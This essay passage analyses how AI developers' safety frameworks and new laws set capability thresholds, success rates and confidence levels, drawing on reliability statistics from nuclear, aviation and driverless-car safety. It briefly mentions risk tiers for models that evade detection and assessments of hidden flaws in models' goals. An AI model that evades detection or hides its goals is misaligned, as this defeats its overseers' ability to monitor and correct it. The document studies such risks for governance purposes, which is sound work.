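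Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were reaching thresholds mostly drafted in 2023. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still assessed a new pair of models against the old High and Critical levels.

Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a rate limit. One of its levels for biological and chemical weapons covers models that would help attackers with few or moderate resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm, an average over possible outcomes, is the quantity Koessler and colleagues want to limit, but Google DeepMind attaches no number to it.

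The companies do use numbers to describe capabilities. One of OpenAI's definitions of Critical self-improvement is that a model makes each new generation of models arrive in a fifth of the time that the same progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Anthropic looks for a doubling in the rate of progress. In its example, developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and use it 3 times as efficiently, which makes 9 times the effective compute. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one:

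$$9\times 9=81$$

So the threshold in this example is an 81-fold increase in a year.

The threshold specifies a precise number but is less precise about the evidence needed to apply it. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes or *expects* the doubling, and if it is *plausible* that automated research accounts for much of it. "Expects" suggests that the doubling is more likely than not, while a cause can be plausible at much lower odds. The word "expects" mattered in November 2026, when, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic decided that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models, not because of anything it had observed in current ones.

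### How often the model has to succeed

A capability threshold is usually defined by something a model "can" do, such as break into a well-protected network. But "can" could describe a model that succeeds once in 50 attempts or one that succeeds 49 times in 50, so a complete threshold must also include a success rate.

The research organisation METR makes the success rate explicit in its measure of how well models handle long tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues, who introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), timed skilled people on tasks in software and research, then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the time a person needs. The curve has roughly this form:

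$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

Here *t* is the time a person takes and *k* controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half, so *h* is called the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Newer models have far longer horizons, but these figures show how much the required success rate can matter. If a company had set its threshold at "can do tasks that take an expert half an hour", the model would have crossed it at a 50% success rate but fallen well short at 80%.

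The horizon does not measure how long the model spends working, and it is a poor guide to very high or very low success rates. With the two figures above, *k* is about 1, and the curve implies that the model would reach 99% success only on tasks of less than 40 seconds. METR found that models of that period succeeded almost every time on tasks of under four minutes. The curve also implies a 10% success rate on tasks of more than eight hours, but the models' success rate fell below 10% at about four hours. A threshold at 99% or 1% therefore needs tests designed for that purpose.

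The right success rate for a threshold depends on the threat. An attacker who can easily retry and can see which attempt worked doesn't need a reliable model. At a 10% success rate, 20 independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. A ten-step research project needs much higher reliability, because a model that completes each step 80% of the time, with nobody catching its mistakes, finishes the project only 11% of the time. A single success rate for all dangerous abilities would be too lax for hacking or too strict for automated research.

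Specifying a success rate doesn't settle how sure the tester must be. In August 2025, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 hour to 4.5 hours. If a threshold were set at a 50% horizon of four hours, GPT-5 would be below it on the best estimate but could be above it, because the interval extends past four hours. The filter in the first section has the same problem, except that here the developer wants a low score.

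The companies' frameworks mostly use words such as "can", "reliably" and "meaningful assistance". For example, OpenAI's middle tier for loss-of-control risk covers a model that can "reliably" evade detection, while its top cyber tier covers one that "can" find and exploit unknown flaws. A reader can guess that "reliably" requires a higher success rate than "can", but can't tell whether a model that evades detection in seven tests out of ten belongs in the middle tier.

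### What the law requires

GovAI points out that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. None of these laws sets a numerical limit on how likely a catastrophe may be, or a percentage for how sure a developer must be.

The EU's rules come closest to a confidence requirement. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025). A signatory must define measurable tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and explain how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable after adding a safety margin for uncertainty about the model, the assessment and the safeguards. The Code mentions, for instance, that testers may have missed some of what a model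 can do, that similar assessments may have proved inaccurate in the past, and that attackers may get around the safeguards.

A confidence level from test data leaves out these doubts, so the margin covers more kinds of uncertainty than the 95% bound on a filter. But the signatory initially decides how large to make the margin, under the supervision of the European Commission's AI Office. A regulator could ask to see how far off a developer's past estimates were and require a margin at least that wide, which would make the requirement fairly definite without putting a universal figure in the Code.

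California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, concerns catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how they assess whether a model has reached one, and how they review their safeguards before release. Developers choose both the thresholds and the standard of proof. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to follow the framework or making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

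This gives legal force to some of the companies' wording, but not necessarily to the wording in their best-known policies. Anthropic handles specific legal definitions in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose, while describing the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. A prosecutor could more easily prove that a company skipped a promised review than that the review reached an unreasonable conclusion.

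The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. A court would ultimately have decided what was unreasonable. Before signing the act, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The act takes effect in January 2027.

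Congress has passed nothing comparable. In December 2026 it had three major proposals before it: Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month in the newsletter Transformer, describes them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require the regulator's approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. These proposals would let a regulator overrule the developer, but how much evidence a developer needed would depend largely on how the regulator used its powers.

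### Whether an outsider can check

In 1951, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent helped write an estimate that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". He meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. His colleagues had approved the wording, but when he asked what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance.

The same can happen with AI. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argues that it is "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive, hidden flaws in their goals. It makes four supporting claims, rating the possibility as "unlikely" in two and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. "Very unlikely" means between 5% and 20% on the scale that US intelligence agencies use, but at most 10% on the scale that the UN's climate panel uses. A reader who applied the first scale would think there was at least a 1 in 20 chance of a very dangerous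 flaw. How much the four claims together lower the estimated risk depends on whether they share assumptions, as with the two legs of the argument at Sizewell B.

The sharpest complaint about wording of this kind is that a developer can hardly break its promise. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the 2025 version for clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it says the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If leadership decides that safeguards sufficiently minimize a risk, outsiders have no figure they can use to dispute that decision.

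Breaches of a numerical rule are easier to detect than breaches of a rule that requires a strong argument. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. The delay was harmless, and Anthropic later extended the interval to six months because the rush had led to worse tests. Still, anyone with the dates could have detected the breach.

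*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (December 2025), is the most detailed comparison of the frameworks. It scored twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries, covering how each company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the process. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so a large part of the shortfall came from companies not adopting each other's best practices. Almost none had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, specified a capability at which it would pause development, or described a systematic way of finding unknown risks.

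These scores weaken the case for thresholds written in words less than they appear to. Marking a company down for having no numerical limit assumes that it should have one, which is the point in dispute. The other two gaps are harder to excuse, because a developer can name the capability at which it would stop, and describe how it searches for new dangers, without estimating any probabilities. The comparison also predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, which loosened some promises and added regular risk reports.

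Developers answer that outsiders should judge a company's argument for safety instead of comparing a number with a limit. Anthropic concedes that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties, probably under national regulation, decide which companies must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. Amodei (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief executive in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators embedded in the companies.

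The law offers a precedent for thresholds written in words. Courts decide whether a driver took reasonable care, or whether a jury could convict beyond reasonable doubt, and judges have mostly refused to attach percentages to those phrases. But the phrases work in court because someone other than the defendant applies them, both sides argue their case, and past rulings show what the phrases mean. AI developers' thresholds have few of these supports so far. Anthropic must seek outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that can automate research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewers get a nearly complete copy and publish their disagreements, but they can't reject the report.

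METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, is an early example of such a review and drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Access to the evidence let METR challenge the company's reading of its own rule, which a member of the public could not have done, but it didn't give METR a way to settle whether "plausible" was enough under that rule.

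## Whether doubt can be folded into one number

Supporters of a plain limit on the failure rate argue that the expected failure probability already accounts for doubt, so a regulator who also asks for a confidence level counts the same doubt twice. Whether they are right depends on how often the system will run before anyone reconsiders the decision, and on what the assessor believes about the worst cases.

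### Why the average is enough for one request

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that a filter misses 2 in 10,000 harmful requests and a 10% chance that it misses 50 in 10,000. The next harmful request can get through in two ways. Either the filter is the good kind and misses it anyway, or it is the bad kind and misses it. Both can't be true, so the assessor adds the two probabilities:

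$$0.9\times0.0002+0.1\times0.005=0.00068$$

This is also the average of the two rates, weighted by how likely the assessor thinks each one is. The same holds for any number of candidate rates. If the assessor gives the rate *p*<sub>*i*</sub> a probability of *w*<sub>*i*</sub>, then

$$P(\text{failure on the next demand})=\sum_i P(\text{failure}\mid p_i)\,w_i=\sum_i p_i w_i=E(p)$$

because the chance of a failure, if the rate is *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, is simply *p*<sub>*i*</sub>. For a continuous range of rates, the sum becomes the integral in the first section.

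Another filter might be known to miss exactly 68 in 100,000. Someone who cares only about the next request has no reason to prefer either filter, because the chance of a miss and the harm from it are the same. A confidence figure couldn't change the choice. Howard (1988) made this argument in *Uncertainty about Probability*, using nuclear power plants as the example. He insisted on the mean and rejected the median, which some people had suggested. The first filter's median miss rate is 0.0002, and a decision based on it would ignore the possibility that the filter is bad.

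Official guidance often recommends that risk analysts describe how uncertain their probabilities are, but *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* (2008) argues that such descriptions often have zero value of information, meaning that they wouldn't lead anyone to a better decision. However, Howard's argument applies only to a single event, and to decisions that people have to make without learning anything more.

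### How doubt raises the average

An assessor who becomes less sure of a failure rate usually has to raise the average, even if their best guess stays the same. Bloomfield and colleagues showed this with a log-normal model, in which the logarithm of the failure rate follows a bell curve. If *σ* is the spread of that curve and the mode is the rate the assessor thinks most likely, then

$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{mode}}=e^{3\sigma^2/2}$$

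They considered a system whose most likely rate is 3 failures in 1,000 demands, inside the SIL 2 band of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The formula gives these results as the spread grows:

| Spread *σ* | Confidence that the system is SIL 2 or better | Expected failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 99% | 0.004 |
| 0.68 | 86% | 0.006 |
| 0.90 | 67% | 0.010 |
| 1.24 | 39% | 0.030 |

At 67% confidence, the assessor still thinks the system is twice as likely as not to be SIL 2 or better. But the average failure probability has reached 1 in 100, and any more doubt would put it in the SIL 1 band. This supports a habit that Bloomfield and colleagues noticed among safety assessors, who often treat a system as SIL 1 when the evidence points to SIL 2.

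The average rises because the curve is lopsided: the true rate could be much further above the best guess than below it. With a symmetrical curve, extra spread wouldn't change the average. Bloomfield and colleagues chose the log-normal partly because reactor safety studies often use it, and they got similar results with another lopsided curve, the gamma distribution.

An experiment also tested whether experts think in this lopsided way. Twelve people from several European countries, all familiar with safety systems, heard a 20-minute presentation about one safety function and judged its probability of failure on demand. They could then ask for more information, first individually and then as a group, before discussing their judgements with each other. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it was SIL 2 or better, yet their beliefs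 implied an expected failure probability of 0.01, at the edge of the SIL 2 band.

The study was small and covered a single system, and because the true failure rate is unknown, nobody can say whether the nine or the three were closer. Bloomfield and colleagues used it only to make a lopsided curve more plausible. The 0.01 figure also leaves out the three doubters. If each of them had said 0.1, for example, the average over all twelve would have been about 0.03. Anyone who expresses a panel's doubt as one number has to decide how much weight to give the doubters.

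The nine experts' answers also show that a reliability target can be the stricter of the two. Suppose an assessor is 96% sure that a filter misses 5 in 10,000 requests, but thinks there is a 4% chance that it misses 1 in 10. If "confidence" means degree of belief, the filter meets a target of 95% confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000, but its expected failure probability is about 4.5 in 1,000, more than four times the limit. The average reflects how bad the filter could be in the remaining 5% of probability, which a 95% confidence target ignores. The confidence target was harder to meet in the first section because 5,000 random requests had practically ruled out a very bad filter.

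In an example from Li and colleagues, treating the averages and standard deviations of a structure's strength and load as uncertain by about 20% each raised the expected failure probability from 0.0027 to 0.022. The 95% interval for the failure probability ran from about 2 in 100 million to 16 in 100.

They accept that an expected value is enough for some decisions, but they object to reporting it alone, because an engineer who sees only 0.022 can't tell whether more data would help. They then added five measurements each of strength and load. The interval moved to between 0.4% and 24%, so the engineers could rule out the very low values and had more reason to worry. The original expected value didn't show how much they could learn from those ten measurements.

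### The worst case

To calculate an average, an assessor must judge how likely each possible rate is, and most experts can't. They may be willing to say that they are 99% sure the rate is below 1 in 10,000, but not how far below it is or how high it could be if they are wrong.

Bloomfield and colleagues worked out the highest average that fits such a statement. Let *x* be the doubt that the rate is below *y*. The expert gives a probability of 1 − *x* to rates between 0 and *y*, and the average is highest if all of that belief sits at *y*. The remaining *x* belongs to rates between *y* and 1, and the worst possibility is that the system always fails. So

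$$P(\text{failure on the next demand})\le(1-x)\,y+x\times1=x+y-xy$$

Suppose a filter has to meet a limit of 1 in 1,000, and the developer hopes to get there by arguing for a stricter claim of 1 in 10,000. Setting *y* to 0.0001 and the bound to 0.001 gives

$$x=\frac{0.001-0.0001}{1-0.0001}\approx0.0009$$

The developer needs 99.91% confidence in the stricter claim. Making the claim even stricter hardly helps, because the doubt alone must be smaller than the limit. Even someone who claims that the filter never fails must be 99.9% sure of it. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, an expert would need more than 99.999% confidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that anyone would believe an expert who claimed to have that much.

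By the same formula, an ordinary confidence target guarantees little by itself. If a regulator knows only that an expert is 95% sure the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, the expected failure probability could be anywhere from 0.005% to 5.1%, a factor of about 1,000, depending on beliefs the expert hasn't stated. The low figure applies if the expert is 95% sure the filter is perfect and believes the miss rate is otherwise only just over the limit.

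Few people would believe that a filter misses either exactly 1 in 10,000 requests or all of them. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a milder assumption, that the expert is wrong by at most a factor of 100. In the example, this caps the miss rate at 1 in 100 and lowers the required confidence from 99.91% to about 91%, but they warn that such an assumption is harder to defend. A software fault or a wrong setting can disable a filter completely, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms, so the claim that the miss rate can't exceed 1 in 100 needs its own evidence.

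Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that, under the worst-case approach, an IEC 61508 SIL 2 claim would need at least 99% confidence. They also suggested that assessors might lower a system's SIL by two or more levels if the argument for the system relies on the quality of its development process.

### What a few tests change

The assessors of the Sizewell B power station used an informal version of this reasoning in the early 1990s. The protection software was supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would do. At one stage, people seemed to argue that because they were reasonably confident of the 1 in 10,000 figure, they could treat 1 in 1,000 as if it were certain.

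Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone can justify that step. They conceded that the bound *x* + *y* − *xy* is too conservative to be useful on its own, and worked out how it changes once the system has handled some demands without a failure. Their expert starts with a given confidence that the failure rate is below 5 in 10,000. The table shows the highest expected failure probability that fits:

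| Failure-free demands | 90% initial confidence | 99% initial confidence | 99%, including a 90% chance that the system is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0105 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.0030 | 0.0026 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 | 0.00040 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00057 | 0.00012 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 | 0.00003 |

The first few tests help so much because they eliminate the worst possibilities. One success proves that the system doesn't always fail. After 50 successes, the most damaging belief the expert could hold is that the system might fail about once in 50 demands, because a system with a much higher failure rate would probably have failed a test, and a much lower rate would matter less. So an expert with 99% initial confidence needs only 10 successes to treat a limit of 1 in 1,000 as met, and one with 90% needs fewer than 100. The Sizewell reasoning can therefore work if the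 test demands are like real ones and the expert's initial confidence is justified. The second condition matters most, since 10 tests alone are weak evidence for a rate of 1 in 1,000.

In the first two columns, the bound can never fall below 0.0005, however many tests the system passes. Bishop and colleagues think a real expert would find this too harsh. They suggest asking whether the system might be perfect, as a simple program with a mathematical proof of correctness might be. If the expert has some belief that it is, the bound keeps falling as the system passes more tests, as the last column shows. This wouldn't help the filter that missed 2 requests in 5,000, because those misses show that it isn't perfect.

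Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how much more testing this caution requires. With a uniform prior, an assessor needs to see 4,602 failure-free demands to be 99% sure that a system will survive the next 46. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to failure rates below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. With the worst set of beliefs that fits those probabilities, the assessor needs 46,861 failure-free demands.

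They defend this severity even when a single failure, combined with very sparse prior beliefs, means that no number of later successes can justify a claim. In their view, anyone who calls this too conservative has overlooked how little the stated evidence rules out. They describe the calculation's meaning fairly, but that doesn't make the result a sensible pass mark, because a rule that rejects nearly everything also rejects good systems. The calculation is more useful as a check on the assessor who was satisfied after 4,602 demands, because it shows how much of that assessor's confidence came from the shape of the prior. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, a thesis from City, University of London, likewise suggests using very conservative results to warn regulators about claims based on less rigorous reasoning.

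Nor is any single worst case safe for every purpose. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that a pessimistic starting belief can lead to an optimistic conclusion. For example, an assessor who thinks a system is either perfect or certain to fail looks very cautious before the first test, but has to conclude after one success that the system is perfect.

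### Two systems with the same average

The main objection to relying on the average is that a regulator's approval usually covers many requests, not just one. Suppose filter A is known to miss 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, at random, while filter B has a 99.9% chance of catching every harmful request and a 0.1% chance of missing them all. Both have an expected failure probability of 0.001.

Over a million harmful requests, both also have an expected total of 1,000 misses. But Filter A will almost certainly miss between 900 and 1,100, while Filter B will miss either none or all million. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give a formula that covers both. If *q* is the chance that a system is perfect and *p* is its failure probability if it isn't, the chance that it survives *n* independent demands is

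$$q+(1-q)(1-p)^n$$

Filter A has *q* = 0 and *p* = 0.001. Filter B has *q* = 0.999 and *p* = 1.

| Harmful requests | Chance that Filter A misses none | Chance that Filter B misses none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 99.9% |

The average can't distinguish them because it describes only the first failure. The chance that two given requests both get through is the average of *p*<sup>2</sup>, which is 1 in a million for Filter A and 1 in 1,000 for Filter B. In general, as Howard showed, the probability of a given number of failures in *n* trials depends on the averages of *p*, *p*<sup>2</sup> and so on up to *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. Once a failure has happened, the chance of another is

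$$P(\text{second failure}\mid\text{first failure})=\frac{E(p^2)}{E(p)}$$

For Filter A this is still 0.001, and for Filter B it is 1. The assessor in the log-normal example would raise the expected failure probability from 0.01 to about 0.022 after one failure. Howard found a similar effect for nuclear plants, where a failure at one can significantly raise the probability people should assign to a failure at another in the same group.

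If every miss does the same amount of harm and nobody can withdraw the filter early, both filters have the same expected harm, and a regulator who cares only about expected harm has no reason to prefer either.

If total harm isn't proportional to the number of misses, either filter could be the better choice. Suppose the filter protects a dangerous recipe, and the first person to obtain it will publish it. Later misses add little harm, so Filter B is far better because it has a 99.9% chance of keeping the recipe secret, while Filter A has practically none. Suppose instead that each miss leads to a poisoning, and hospitals can treat 1,000 cases over a year but not a million. Filter A is then safer. A confidence target of 95% wouldn't help the regulator here, because Filter B meets it for any limit on the miss rate, and Filter A doesn't meet a limit of "below 1 in 1,000".

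The difference also matters if someone can react to a failure. If the operator notices the first miss and switches Filter B off, the expected number of misses over the million requests falls from 1,000 to 0.001. Watching Filter A doesn't help in this way, because the operator learns nothing new from its misses. Filter B's advantage depends on someone noticing the failure quickly.

Strigini and Povyakalo describe an aviation case in which the two ways of judging a system conflict. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an aircraft's software has no dangerous faults, and that otherwise it causes a disaster on 1 flight in 100. They argue that this 90% confidence would satisfy the rule that nobody should anticipate a catastrophic failure in the lifetime of an aircraft type. But the expected failure probability is 1 in 1,000 per flight, which no airline passenger would accept. Strigini and Povyakalo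 would ask for evidence that the failure rate is low even if the software has faults.

For a well-tested system, the average is often a good enough guide to the near future. With a uniform prior, the filter with 2 misses in 5,000 has a 58% chance of missing none of the next 1,000 harmful requests. Treating its average miss rate of 0.0006 as exact gives 55%. Over the next 10,000 requests, the chance is 3.7%, but treating the average as exact gives 0.25%. This shortcut becomes unreliable once the filter handles more requests in use than it did in testing, which a popular chatbot's filter might do within days.

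A regulator could still fold all the doubt into one number by limiting the probability of a different event, such as allowing at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of more than 2,000 misses in the first million harmful requests. Filter A would pass this rule and Filter B would fail, without any separate confidence level. The filter with 2 misses in 5,000 would also fail, because there is about a 0.3% chance that its true miss rate is above 2 in 1,000. But to calculate this probability, an assessor has to estimate how likely very high failure rates are, and Bishop and colleagues note that experts are very poor at estimating the extreme ends of a distribution.

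## How much confidence testing can provide

Experts are poor judges of extreme failure rates, so a regulator would rather measure those rates. A few thousand automated requests may be enough to check a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 requests, but no test of finished software could run long enough to check aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Cars and chatbots fall between these cases, and what testing can show about them depends on how rare the failure is and how closely the tests resemble real use.

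### A billion hours without a failure

Two papers from 1993 worked out how far testing falls short of the strictest limits. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight-control system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the average time to a failure is

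$$\mu=\frac{10}{-\ln(1-10^{-9})}\approx10^{10}\ \text{hours}$$

or more than a million years. If testers run *n* copies at once, replace any that fail and stop at the *r*th failure, the test takes *μr*/*n* hours on average. With 10,000 copies, the first failure takes 114 years. To distinguish this system from one that fails ten times as often, with a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of about 1%, the testers have to wait for three failures, which takes 342 years.

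Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from debugging, since a program's failure rate usually falls as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

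The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one run in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about 3 runs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. An AI company that puts a second filter behind the first and multiplies their miss rates risks underestimating how often both will miss the same input.

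Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an assessor can conclude from a long run without failures. Suppose the assessor starts from a uniform prior. After *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

$$P(\text{no failure in the next }t\text{ hours})=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it would need to have already run for a billion.

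An assessor who starts with a favourable opinion of a system needs less testing, but most of the assessor's final confidence then comes from that opinion. In one example, a system must have an even chance of lasting a million hours, and testers can run it for only 1,000. An assessor who is satisfied by this test might have put the chance at 46% beforehand. The test added only four percentage points, so the assessor needs some other justification for the initial 46%.

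Littlewood and Strigini doubted that other evidence could make up for the limits of testing. A company might point to its development method, but even if all ten systems built with that method have succeeded, an assessor who starts from a uniform prior should be only 11/12, or 92%, sure that the next will succeed. Combining this record with other kinds of evidence, such as a mathematical proof, raises confidence somewhat, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed.

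Testing for very low failure rates is impractical even without a required confidence level. Under the uniform prior, the expected failure rate after *t*<sub>0</sub> failure-free hours is 1/*t*<sub>0</sub>, and the 95% upper bound is about 3/*t*<sub>0</sub>. Meeting a limit of one failure in a billion hours would therefore take a billion failure-free hours under a reliability target and about three billion under a 95% confidence target.

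One solution is to avoid relying on software for such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidance for Britain's nuclear industry that barred anyone from assuming safety-critical software fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate protection.

Butler and Finelli found one exception to their argument, a system that rarely receives inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure in their example falls from a million years to 16 days. They set this exception aside because flight computers don't work that way. A chatbot filter comes much closer, since testers can run thousands of copies in parallel and don't have to wait for real attackers. Three million independent requests without a miss would support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the filter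 misses no more than one request in a million. It is hard to get three million realistic requests and, for a full chatbot, to judge whether each answer was harmful.

### Driving 275 million miles

People die in car crashes often enough that a large fleet can gather meaningful evidence about them. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The zero-failure formula gives

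$$n=\frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx275\ \text{million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock's other calculations allow for failures, which makes the distances much longer:

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
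| The rate to within 20%, at 95% confidence | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate lower than human drivers', at 95% confidence, with an 80% chance of success if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The 11 billion mile figure applies to a car that is slightly safer than a human driver. A fleet with a death rate 80% lower than that of human drivers would have a 55% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. If the rule allowed up to two deaths in 578 million miles, which gives the same 95% confidence, that fleet would pass 87% of the time.

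The software researcher Derek Jones complained on an engineers' mailing list that the report had put numbers into basic formulas under simplistic assumptions. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the report's argument was sound when the only evidence is accident-free miles, if the car and how people use it stay the same.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has now driven almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. According to Waymo, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published reductions imply roughly these numbers:

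| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo had three crashes in the most serious group, compared with 58 expected of human drivers. The 95% upper bound for a count of three is 7.75, so if the human figure is right, the data support a reduction of at least about 87%. The counts include crashes that other drivers caused, so this result doesn't depend on finding Waymo blameless.

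Outside researchers have reached similar conclusions from less data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, analyzed federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, excluding duplicates and incidents too minor for a person to report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that this left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% below human drivers' rate. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

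Waymo's crash rate is much further below the human rate for some types of crash than for others. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) divided the crashes in Waymo's first 56.7 million miles into 11 types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In Waymo's newer data, injury crashes of this type are 96% below the human figure, while rear-end injury crashes are 48% below it. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag against an expected 13, a difference that could easily be luck.

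The claim about deaths still lacks this support. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result, and it doesn't report fatal crashes separately. Passing 275 million miles won't be enough, because that figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person died. Waymo didn't cause the crash, but its injury comparison would count it. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. The right distance for Waymo's service may also be different because the human rate of 1.09 covers all US roads, while Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways.

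Smaller samples support weaker conclusions. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta because it has had none there. But human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have about a 15% chance of having none. IIHS found a crash rate in Austin 4% above the human rate, also based on few crashes. Outsiders can't calculate crash rates for other companies, because those companies don't publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that file reports, but a company that crashes often can still have a reassuring mix.

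Waymo's figures also combine many versions of its software, because separating them would leave too little data for each. Researchers have done the same with older safety features such as automatic braking. The data are therefore strong evidence about Waymo's driving so far, but weaker evidence about next month's update. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. An assessor has to be confident that the update introduced no serious new fault before counting miles driven on earlier versions as evidence of its safety.

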